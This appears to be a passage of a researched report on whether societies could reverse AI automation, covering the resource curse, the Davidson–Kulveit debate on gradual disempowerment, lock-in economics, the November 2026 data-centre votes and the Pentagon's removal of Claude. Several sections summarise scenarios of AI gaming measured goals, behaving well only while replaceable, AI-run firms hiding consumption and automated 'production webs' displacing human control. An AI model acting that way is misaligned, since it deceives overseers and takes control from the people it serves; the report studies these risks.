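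Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong sign of an oil curse before the 1970s, but a pronounced curse from about 1980. Since then, countries without much oil had become democratic at more than twice the rate of those that produced at least $100 of oil per person a year. The difference was fivefold for countries that produced at least $500 per person.

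They also found a flaw in the country-by-country comparison. Suppose oil states rise from 20 to 30 on a 100-point scale of democracy while other states rise from 30 to 60. The oil states have fallen further behind, but someone who looked only at them would see progress and conclude that oil did no harm.

The timing suggests that oil held back democracy only once rulers controlled the money from it. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies took most of the profit from oil outside the West. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. According to one study that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that this change in control was the cause, because reliable data on nationalisation are lacking.

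The effect is modest. In one version of their model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years. Placing the change in 1984 instead of 1980 raises the drop to 4.7 points. By their estimate, oil explains only about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within the authoritarian countries it affects.

Most of the evidence also concerns dictatorships that lasted rather than democracies that fell. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find oil has no average effect on existing democracies. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) describes robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable. There are regional exceptions, though. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning, which found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those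 without it.

Norway is the best-known democracy to have prospered on oil. In 1995, its fuel exports were worth about 13% of national output, which put it sixteenth on Ross's list of oil-reliant states. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, and already had honest officials and working courts. It put its oil income into a national fund now worth more than $300,000 per person.

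If a country is already democratic, this record is fairly reassuring about its government becoming somewhat less dependent on taxing people. It is less informative about a government losing nearly all of that dependence, because oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, and Norway still needs people to teach, nurse, police and fight.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the oil comparison to AI. States build schools and companies pay good salaries partly because educated, contented workers bring in more money. If AI brings in the money instead, Drago and Laine expect states and companies to invest in AI and neglect people. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and a large rise in that share at the expense of personal income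 tax would be a warning.

Drago and Laine acknowledge that rulers with oil money don't always neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each country had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. One explanation, which Drago and Laine take from political scientists, is that a credible threat of revolt led Oman's rulers to share the money. An automated state might not face such a threat, since AI surveillance and drones could defeat a revolt.

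The comparison may understate the danger in other ways. Oil runs out, which gives an oil state some reason to develop its people's skills first, whereas AI keeps improving. Unlike oil, AI could also guard a palace or run a ministry.

But AI may be less dangerous than oil in other respects. A government can control an oilfield much more easily than it can control software that many companies can write and run. If AI profits go first to companies, the state will have to tax them, and the companies may gain the bargaining power that taxpayers lose. That could also be bad for citizens, but it differs from a ruler living on oil sales, and evidence from the 1970s suggests that the difference matters.

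In the comments on *The Intelligence Curse* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how resources affect a country. A reply defending the essays cites the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued that a country's main source of revenue shapes its institutions unless it had already built a strong state. Her exception explains Norway, but it also limits how far the essays' prediction applies to other well-run democracies.

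Another reader thinks coups, propaganda and lobbying would take power from people sooner than a loss of economic value would. The reply is that coups and lobbying become much easier once people's work no longer matters. The two views are compatible. For example, a general who needs 50,000 soldiers to seize a capital could face many refusals, which using 50,000 drones instead may eliminate.

### When the rich need nobody else

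In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes how a small elite could end up with nearly all the power. Carvalho presents this as an extreme risk, not a forecast.

A government that fears falling behind China could reasonably exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, fund the leading firms, limit competition between them and protect their models from theft. With cheap capital and light regulation, these firms could then buy up power suppliers, chipmakers and the businesses that use AI. They could also raise prices for customers who depend on them. Once an accountancy firm has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its work around one AI system, the supplier can take much of its profit, because rehiring staff or switching to a worse system would cost the firm more.

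AI companies would also gain political power. As people lost their jobs, income tax revenue would fall just when more of them needed benefits. The government would have to bargain with the companies for revenue, which would give them a say in how it spent the money.

This part of the scenario depends on advanced AI remaining expensive and hard to copy. Carvalho notes that cheap, openly available models, such as the one the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, would make the leading companies less dominant. Profits might still go mostly to the firms that build products on the models, much as Google and Amazon gained more from the internet than many of the companies that built its equipment.

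Another part of the scenario would hold even if AI were cheap. Through most of history, the rich have needed other people's labour. A feudal lord depended on a steward, a blacksmith and the peasants who grew his food, and had some customary duties towards them. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow its food, build its houses and clean them. The family used to sell cars, hire staff and buy food, all of which the government could tax. Now it buys and sells almost nothing, so the government has little income to tax and the family has no economic reason to care whether the public is healthy or educated.

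The state could still tax land or the robots themselves, if it had the power to collect. Carvalho argues that the family would have less reason to allow this. European elites accepted welfare states and wider voting rights partly because they feared strikes and revolution. Governments already use AI against unrest. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after protests, and that the systems helped quell further unrest.

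### Whether people would keep their wealth

In Carvalho's scenario, a few people stay in control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that everyone could lose control, including the rich. Davidson finds this much less convincing, first because some people would still own shares, land and machines after people stopped earning wages, and AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, companies can run more copies until competition drives those wages down to the cost of running a copy. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give people the proceeds.

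Jan Kulveit replies that owning capital is less secure than it looks. Holding a share of the whole economy is hard while new industries are replacing old ones. England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership and taxation also depend on a state that will enforce them. And people may nominally own an income without controlling it. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though he no longer has much say over it.

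Davidson asks why living entirely on capital would make people more dependent on the state than they are today, since the state already enforces property rights. One reply on Kulveit's behalf is that a worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry. People who lived entirely on capital would be in the pensioner's position.

According to the same reply, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. Davidson answers that such rules would concentrate wealth among the people who can invest rather than transfer it to AI. That seems right, but it offers little reassurance to people without shares.

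They also disagree about whether AI systems could save. Davidson thinks a system that earns only its running costs can never build up wealth. One reply is that the same reasoning would show that companies can never grow, since competition also pushes their profits towards zero. Yet some companies earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. An AI-run company might also disguise its own consumption as business spending, which would make it hard to tax.

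Davidson extends the argument about wealth to culture. He argues that AI may produce most films and articles, but people with money will decide which ones succeed. He also expects that people harmed by addictive content will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it can change the demand. As an example, he says that anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan influence Elon Musk's opinions, even though Musk is enormously richer than the people running them.

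Davidson points out that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. But owners may care more about income than about what they spread. Shareholders in a company that makes misleading clickbait can profit from it without wanting to read it. Another commenter more hopefully suggests that people who favour human control could fund just 1% of the content and still make that share about as engaging as the rest, because AI would make good content cheap.

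### Whether truthful AI could protect people

Davidson also argues that AI that reliably does what people want (well-aligned AI) would warn them in time. A president or chief executive could ask a truthful, extremely capable AI adviser where current policy was leading. Citizens could each have an AI that represented their political interests. Davidson says that if such systems were wiser than people, refusing to hand decisions to them could be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make important decisions.

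Kulveit asks whom a government's AI would be aligned with. If it served the state as an institution, officials might approve decisions they had not really made. If it served the president personally, the country would have moved towards a dictatorship. Davidson replies that officials would foresee this and could change the AI's goals, or give it the state's formal duty to protect its people. That depends on who would have the authority to change those goals, and Kulveit doubts that formal authority would remain real.

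According to another reply, truthful advisers might indeed be enough to prevent coordination failures, but this raises the question of why political leaders so often choose or listen to bad advisers now. If leaders prefer flattery, companies can sell them flattering advice.

Good advice also doesn't settle conflicts between the people who receive it. Suppose two countries would together gain 100 units by slowing an arms race. One wants 60 because it is ahead, and the other wants 60 because it is poorer. Each has an honest AI that represents it faithfully, so each AI presses for 60. One of Kulveit's co-authors makes the general point that cooperation usually creates a bargaining problem with no clearly correct division of the gains. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates, among other measures, but doubt that giving individuals more influence would be enough by itself.

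Davidson describes a further obstacle while trying to make the best case for the other side. Before one country could trust another's AI to keep a promise, its own AI might have to inspect the other's training data and code. The other country would refuse unless it already trusted the inspecting AI not to pass on its secrets.

### Whether a few people would stay in charge

Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence, but expects a small group of owners, executives and officials to keep theirs. Davidson guesses that if technical alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies seem unlikely to compete so fiercely that they all lose control, especially with truthful AI to warn them.

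Kulveit thinks this misdescribes large organisations, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution and can't redirect it at will. British monarchs, for example, kept their titles while their power passed to others. But another commenter points out that Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and that later kings gave up power knowing what could happen if they refused. This history therefore fits a violent takeover better than a gradual loss of power that nobody resists.

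Leaders might also accept the loss knowingly. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines someone who agrees to let an AI take over in exchange for a hundred years of wealth and power. If enough people made that bargain, others might have to do the same to keep up.

Most citizens would lose their influence whether a hundred people held power or no one did, so the two outcomes might look similar to them. But the difference matters a great deal for reversal, because a hundred people who still controlled the machines could change course if something persuaded them to. If nobody controlled the machines, persuasion would have no effect. So if Davidson's version proved irreversible, the more likely reason would be that the people in charge were unwilling to reverse it, while in Kulveit's version it would be that they were unable to.

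### Waiting until the problem appears

Gradual change should leave people time to respond, which a coup or an AI takeover might not. Davidson argues that people will understand the problem much better once it begins, and could then use powerful AI to help solve it. That makes it reasonable to work on more sudden dangers first. The alignment problem might also shrink in the meantime, because millions of AI systems doing research, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, could spend years making AI serve people better.

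Kulveit and colleagues reply that the process could damage the means of correcting it. By the time people were alarmed, they might be less able to threaten strikes and have less money to spend, and much of their news might come from systems whose owners didn't want to alarm them. One co-author worries most that people will come to believe that handing over power quickly is good, and so welcome the loss even though they see it clearly.

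Davidson doubts that culture could change that much, because radical change often depends on older generations dying and people may soon live much longer. One reply is that old people usually lose influence well before they die, as they leave work and become less involved in the institutions where others make decisions. Automation could cause people of every age to lose influence in the same way.

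In Davidson's strongest version of the argument, some twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs compete to sell AI that flatters its users, and people adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing. Companies stop offering AI that is truthful on awkward subjects because it makes them look bad. Davidson finds this version coherent and better than expected, but still unlikely, because users will demand accuracy wherever they can check it, and honesty learned there may carry over to other subjects.

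The case for waiting depends on how much bargaining power people would still have when they acted. A country that noticed the problem while most of its people still worked and paid taxes could respond in the usual ways. If it noticed twenty years later, its people might have much less to bargain with, even if they understood the problem perfectly.

### Three premises that decide the matter

Ownership determines how much people lose when their wages disappear. Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI once to give everyone capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year. They would still need courts to stop a later government from confiscating their capital, so broad ownership would reduce their dependence on the state without ending it. If a few families owned nearly everything,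 most people would lose their economic influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

The dispute about alignment is partly about what the word means. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He accepts that it would not happen if AI did what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Davidson thinks meeting the first, lower standard would already remove most of the danger. Competition could also keep people from using a solution to alignment they already had, if safe AI performs much worse than less safe AI, as one of Kulveit's co-authors expects.

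Coordination is easiest to imagine among the leaders of a few states and AI companies. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish a broken promise, and AI might help them reach agreements and verify compliance. But an agreement to slow AI development would not bind the many firms and public bodies that use existing systems to replace people.

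## Finding what keeps a society from changing course

Even if most firms and public bodies in a country came to prefer giving some work back to people, they might not do it, because whoever went first would be at a disadvantage. Economists call this lock-in, where an arrangement persists because leaving it costs too much or because many parties would have to leave together. They disagree about how often it happens.

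### Keyboards, railways and video recorders

Typewriter makers arrived at the QWERTY keyboard in the 1870s, after rearranging the keys to stop the metal typebars from jamming. Better machines soon removed that problem, and rival layouts went on sale, yet by the mid-1890s the American industry was settling on QWERTY. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, attributes this largely to touch typing, which instructors first taught for QWERTY machines. Because offices wanted a keyboard that typists knew and typists wanted to learn the one offices had, each new QWERTY machine or typist made the layout more attractive to the next buyer or student. Manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists, since rearranging the keys was cheap and relearning them was hard. No one had designed this system as a whole or was in charge of changing it.

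Automation could have similar features. If hospitals, insurers and pharmacies connect their AI systems, a hospital that goes back to human clerks may struggle to deal with the others, even if it can still find trained clerks.

Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed how a series of sensible choices can lead to a worse result for everyone. The payoffs below are a selection from one of Arthur's examples, as reproduced in Puffert's *Path Dependence*. A user's payoff depends on how many others have already adopted the same technology.

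| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

Suppose A is software that replaces hospital staff and B is software that helps them do their jobs. The first hospital chooses A because it gains 10 from A and would gain only 4 from B. Every later hospital also chooses A, which improves as more hospitals use it, while B has no users and so does not improve. If 100 hospitals adopt A, they gain 1,450 in total, but they would have gained 1,750 from B. At the start, a subsidy of a little over 6 would have persuaded a hospital to choose B. After 90 hospitals have adopted A, the subsidy would have to be more than 15. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge an established technology.

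Liebowitz and Margolis reply in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that costly lock-in is much rarer than such examples suggest. They accept that early choices have lasting effects, and that people sometimes regret choices made with poor information. But they doubt that people often stay with an inferior technology when they know of a better one that is worth the cost of switching. If B will eventually pay more, its owner can sell it to the first users at a loss and recover the money later.

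The history of video recorders suggests that an early lead does not always lock in a technology. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years, but the rival VHS format used a larger cassette that could record for longer. VHS went on sale there in 1977 and outsold Betamax within months. Even the QWERTY keyboard is a doubtful example of a costly mistake. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak keyboard were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most.

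Railways are a better example for the other side. Most engineers have favoured tracks wider than the standard gauge, which comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. The standard gauge survived because new trains have to fit old track and run on neighbouring lines. Puffert adds that people choosing a new technology usually can't foresee its later payoffs, so it is hard to know which option to subsidise until it is too late.

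Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is less reassuring when applied to automation than to video recorders. A company that owns a video format can profit from promoting it, but no company owns the option of staffing hospitals with people. Liebowitz and Margolis also treat an outcome as efficient if changing it would cost more than the change is worth, including the cost of getting everyone to agree. A society could therefore be stuck with an arrangement that most people disliked but that still counted as efficient under this definition.

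### Ten firms that would rather go back

Suppose all ten firms in an industry have replaced their staff with AI and now regret it, perhaps because the people they laid off were also their customers. If only one firm returns to human staff, it loses 5, because its costs rise and its rivals' costs don't. If all ten return, each gains 3. So no firm moves first, even though all ten would prefer to return together.

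The remedy depends on what a firm would earn by keeping its AI while the other nine went back.

| | Firm returns to human staff | Firm keeps AI (easier case) | Firm keeps AI (harder case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other firm returns | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine others return | +3 | 0 | +7 |

In the easier case, a firm gains nothing by holding out, so the tenth firm will want to follow the other nine. A contract that takes effect only when all ten have signed would be enough, if competition law allowed it. No firm would risk losing 5, and none would have a reason to cheat.

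In the harder case, a firm that keeps its AI while the others return takes customers from them and earns 7 instead of 3. Each firm would then like to sign the contract and break it, which is the problem described in *The AI Layoff Trap*. If a law fines any firm 6 for keeping its AI, a firm that keeps it while the others return earns only 1, which is less than the 3 it would gain by returning. If no other firm returns, it loses 6 by keeping its AI and only 5 by returning. Each firm therefore does best by returning, whatever it expects the others to do. All ten return, each gains 3, and nobody pays the fine.

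The law fails if foreign competitors can ignore it. Suppose firms abroad keep their AI and sell to the same customers at lower prices. The ten domestic firms obey the law, lose sales, and each end up 4 worse off instead of 3 better off. Together they lose 40, and they will press the government to repeal the law. The government could also apply the rule to imports, but that wouldn't help domestic firms that sell abroad. A national law would work better for services that people have to buy nearby, such as nursing homes.

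### Competition between firms

To find out whether competition keeps a firm from going back to human workers, one can ask its managers whether they would go back if rivals had to do the same. If they still wouldn't, the firm probably keeps AI because it does the job better or more cheaply. The experience of firms that rehire people is better evidence than managers' answers. If several rehire and quickly lose customers, competition does make it hard to go back.

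*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this pressure could build up. AI first writes emails and handles paperwork, then supervises departments, and eventually manages supply chains too complex for any person. This speeds up business, so firms need more AI to keep up. People lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods, much as shutting down the power grid would. The paper calls this "irreversible entanglement", but the term mainly refers to how giving up the systems keeps getting harder. The paper doesn't measure how quickly this happens, and the speed probably varies a great deal between industries.

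In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines companies that let software manage their staff. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Their goods are so cheap that courts can't easily find the companies harmful, because harm under competition law depends mainly on whether consumers are worse off.

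In one version of the story, regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or fall behind. When people finally ask for a shutdown, governments see no way to carry it out without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch varies whether managers or engineers automate first, and whether human banks adapt, to show that the result needn't depend on any one company. Closing a company would achieve little if others took over its business. In every version, the companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. This ending assumes that the companies no longer serve their shareholders, since they would otherwise have little reason to destroy the shareholders' water supply. Countries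 could undercut one another's rules even if companies still served their shareholders.

Early signs of a production web would include automated companies selling mostly to one another and contracts that require replies faster than any person could give. Requiring a human to approve each decision might not help much. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi argues that the approvers would often be the slowest part of the process and would know that they might be replaced if they objected too often.

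### Rivalry between states

States have the same problem as the ten firms, but no government above them can fine the ones that hold out. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country could not remove AI from its armed forces without being outmatched by those that kept it. They also doubt that rivals would honour a treaty to halt dangerous AI development unless they could verify each other's compliance. Verification might be harder for military use, since a drone that chooses its own targets can look identical to one that waits for a human order.

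Economic rivalry constrains a country less tightly than military rivalry does. A country that went back to human tax inspectors would pay more to collect taxes, but that alone wouldn't put it at risk of invasion. If it did the same in many sectors, though, the added costs could over the years leave it poorer than its neighbours and less able to pay for its defence.

Rivalry is probably the obstacle to changing course when ministers defend an AI system mainly by pointing out that another country has one. A stricter test is whether they would give it up under a treaty they could verify. If they would, better inspection might remove the obstacle. Ministers who would still refuse probably want the system for other reasons, such as controlling their own population.

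### Savings, taxes and lobbying

Owning investments in AI can make people who oppose automation reluctant to reverse it. If a pension fund holds 30% of its money in AI companies and a new law halves their value, the fund loses 15% of its assets. Someone who lost a job to AI might then oppose the law because it threatens their pension. One fund can sell its AI shares gradually, but prices would collapse if every fund tried to sell at once, so the funds also face a coordination problem.

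One could recognise this obstacle by estimating how much ordinary savers would lose under a proposed restriction, and by watching whether governments start to treat AI share prices as a matter of public welfare. Money already spent on equipment is a weaker obstacle. A firm may keep using machines it regrets buying because running them costs less than replacing them, but Puffert notes that this reason lasts only as long as the machines do.

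Tax revenue can have a similar effect on governments, whether or not they still need their citizens' work. According to Fortune (2025), supporters of data centres argue that they bring growth and tax revenue to stagnant regions. A town that spends the money on a swimming pool can later close the data centre and keep the pool, but if it has hired teachers with the money, closing the data centre will force it to dismiss them or raise other taxes. The best sign of dependence is therefore the share of regular spending that relies on AI companies, after subtracting any tax breaks the town gave them.

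Lobbying is easy to see, but its effect is hard to judge, since a company may spend heavily and still lose. Technology companies and their allies lost nearly everywhere in the November 2026 votes on data centres. They had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to the group Data Center Resistance, cited in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Lobbying is more clearly an obstacle when most voters want a change, know what they want, and don't get it for years. It may work better on the details of procurement rules or liability law, which few voters follow, than on plans for a data centre that people can see from their homes.

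### Laws and contracts that assume AI

A law can make human work illegal in practice without mentioning people. Suppose a parliament requires banks to check every payment for fraud within one second. No human team could comply, so a bank that wanted to bring back human checkers would first have to get the law changed. To find such rules, officials could look for deadlines and workloads that only machines can manage, and check whether each rule has an exception for an AI failure.

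Contracts can also bind a government after political support for them has ended. A ministry with a twenty-year contract for AI services might owe the supplier compensation if it left early. Property law already has a similar effect on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects approved projects from limits that voters adopt later. It also advises developers to check whether their agreements have "change-in-law provisions", which settle who bears the cost of new restrictions.

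Legal commitments are among the easiest obstacles to remove in advance. A legislature can add an expiry date to a rule, and a ministry can negotiate a right to leave a contract. Negotiating that right is harder after the supplier has borrowed money based on the contract.

### When nobody can tell whether a reform worked

Even if these obstacles were small, reformers would need to know what to change. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes how people might gradually lose that knowledge. He starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that matter. Reducing reported crime, for example, is easier to measure than preventing crime. AI that learns by trial and error can pursue a measurable goal very effectively, and it may learn to discourage complaints if that lowers reported crime faster than better policing does.

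At first, people notice such problems and correct them, perhaps by adding a survey of victims. As the system becomes more complex, they need AI to design the corrections too, and they judge that AI by another measure that can go wrong. Eventually, millions of automated processes, each optimized for its own simple target, work against large reforms. Some countries may slow down, but Christiano expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they will be getting richer for a while.

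Christiano also describes a faster ending, in which some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while people could still replace them, and stop behaving well when a war or natural disaster makes recovery impossible. If people have dealt promptly with every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into reducing their dependence on AI.

In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano compares widespread delegation to AI to hiring 100 billion employees. People would have nobody else to do the work, and the employees could stop them from taking the work back. Christiano says almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose undoing the change.

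Both accounts describe what happens if people fail to make AI that tries to do what they want. If they succeed, AI could help them find better measures and explain when a figure is misleading, provided that officials want to know. People can detect the problem by comparing the official measure with an independent one. If reported crime falls by half while hospitals treat as many stab wounds as before, the police figures probably no longer reflect what people care about.

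### Institutions that could outlast their founders

Lock-in has usually ended eventually because rulers died, their successors wanted something else, or a rival invented a better weapon. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. He draws on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman.

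Suppose a government that dominates the world wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to understand the constitution and pursue the goal of enforcing it. It then gives the AGI control of the police and army, or builds automated forces that obey the AGI in any dispute. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so no accident or attack can destroy them all. Because an AI may change as it learns, the government also keeps the original version, which it can reload to check that later versions still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to bringing back Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

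Similarly, two countries that could inspect each other's AI could make a treaty binding by building its terms into both countries' automated forces. Other technologies might also make change less likely, for example by letting leaders live indefinitely or design AI citizens who would never want to rebel.

The argument assumes that AI will become capable enough to run these institutions, that its makers will be able to give it exact and lasting goals, and that it will have the force to defeat opponents at home. It also assumes that foreign powers will be absent, cooperative or unable to attack successfully. MacAskill thinks a single dominant power is reasonably likely to emerge in the decades after AGI, but isn't confident that any of these events will happen.

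Holden Karnofsky has used the idea of lock-in to argue that this century may be the most important in history, but he counts it among the weakest points of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls an earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years. But an arrangement could make automation irreversible in practice without lasting nearly that long.

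MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward, because the people in power might be able to change society but never choose to. AI could also protect the ability to reverse automation, for example by enforcing a constitution that guarantees voters the right to take any public service back from machines. People would have to write that guarantee while they still had the power to insist on it, and trust the AI to carry out an order that reduced its own role.

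### The data-centre votes of November 2026

Voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026. National Law Review reports that they favoured new limits or requirements in 40. Other outlets count a few more measures but also report only one defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. That measure would have required only public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

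The margins were often large. In Ohio, 76% of voters in Urbana and 77% in Hubbard voted to ban data centres. Voters in Piqua passed a ban by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved a project for Meta, including the mayor, as WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports. These voters could still overrule a rich industry and punish officials who had sided with it. They did so against the wishes of President Trump, who says communities that reject data centres will become "backwards and poor", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

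The measures restrict less than some headlines suggest. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is about votes in individual towns and counties, not statewide bans, and many of the measures weren't bans. Some apply only to projects above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts. Others pause construction, for 180 days for example, or require voters to approve new projects. One of the strictest, in Kansas, bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

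Under all of these limits, a local bank or hospital can still use AI that runs on computers elsewhere. Existing data centres can generally keep operating, and according to National Law Review they should become more valuable as it gets harder for new competitors to build their own. Their owners might therefore accept limits on construction but fight any attempt to close the centres they already have. Developers can also build in the next county instead, much as customers in the ten-firm example can buy from abroad.

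The votes are also weak evidence about automation, because many voters had other reasons. Organisers heard mostly about electricity bills, and opponents also worried about water, pollution and farmland. A town that rejects a new building gives up some possible jobs and tax revenue, but nobody loses a service they already use. Voting to take AI out of the local hospital could mean longer waits or higher taxes for the voters themselves.

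Limits that cover a wider area would be harder to avoid. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) reported that at least 11 states were considering laws to pause new data centres earlier that year. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants voters to decide in 2027 on a state constitutional amendment that would prohibit data centres drawing more than 25 megawatts. If it passed, developers could no longer avoid limits by moving to another Ohio town, but they could still build in Indiana.

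## Removing an AI system from an institution

Governments and companies have tried several times since 2023 to remove AI systems that people already relied on, which is a harder test of reversibility than voting against a new data centre. The largest attempt was the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude in 2026.

### The Pentagon and Claude

Anthropic passed the Pentagon's security reviews for classified work in late 2024, before any other AI company. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the classified networks. Staff used it mainly to sift and summarise intelligence, and it was not connected to weapons. It also worked inside the Maven Smart System, software from the defence company Palantir that the military uses to organise intelligence and identify possible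 targets.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted explicit limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms from hostile countries.

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude had helped to start the quarrel. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports that Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took the question as a sign that Anthropic might one day cut off access, and realised that the military had no alternative.

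On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon up to six months, according to CBS News' *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military used Claude in the war. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Pentagon's Anthropic products, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported.

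Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, issued the detailed instructions in a memo of 6 March. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that she gave commanders 180 days to remove the technology, which moved the deadline from late August to 2 September. The affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors also had to stop using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for a critical activity with no viable alternative. Applicants had to submit a plan for managing the risk.

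A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple. But engineers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build some of Maven's workflows, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Reviewers would then have to approve each changed system for military use. In a March Reuters report carried by Military Times, Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, estimated that approval could take 12 to 18 months where a new system replaced an existing one.

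Users had to adjust too. Every model makes characteristic mistakes, and people who have worked with one for months learn which answers to check. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, worried that staff would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Switching suppliers could therefore make errors more likely for a while, even if the new model was just as accurate.

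Many staff didn't want to stop using Claude. According to Reuters, IT staff complained that they had only just persuaded people to use AI, and developers faced losing agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Some were "slow-rolling" the switch because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Others obeyed because they feared for their careers. One official said that staff had gone back to doing some tasks by hand that they had used Claude for, such as searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel.

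The hope of a settlement was not unreasonable, because the courts took until September to rule on the Pentagon's order. MeriTalk reports that a judge in California sided with Anthropic on 27 August in a challenge to the government's broader restrictions. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. Until then, an office that quickly dismantled its Claude workflows risked having to rebuild them.

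### Whether Claude had gone

Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. He said everything in Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

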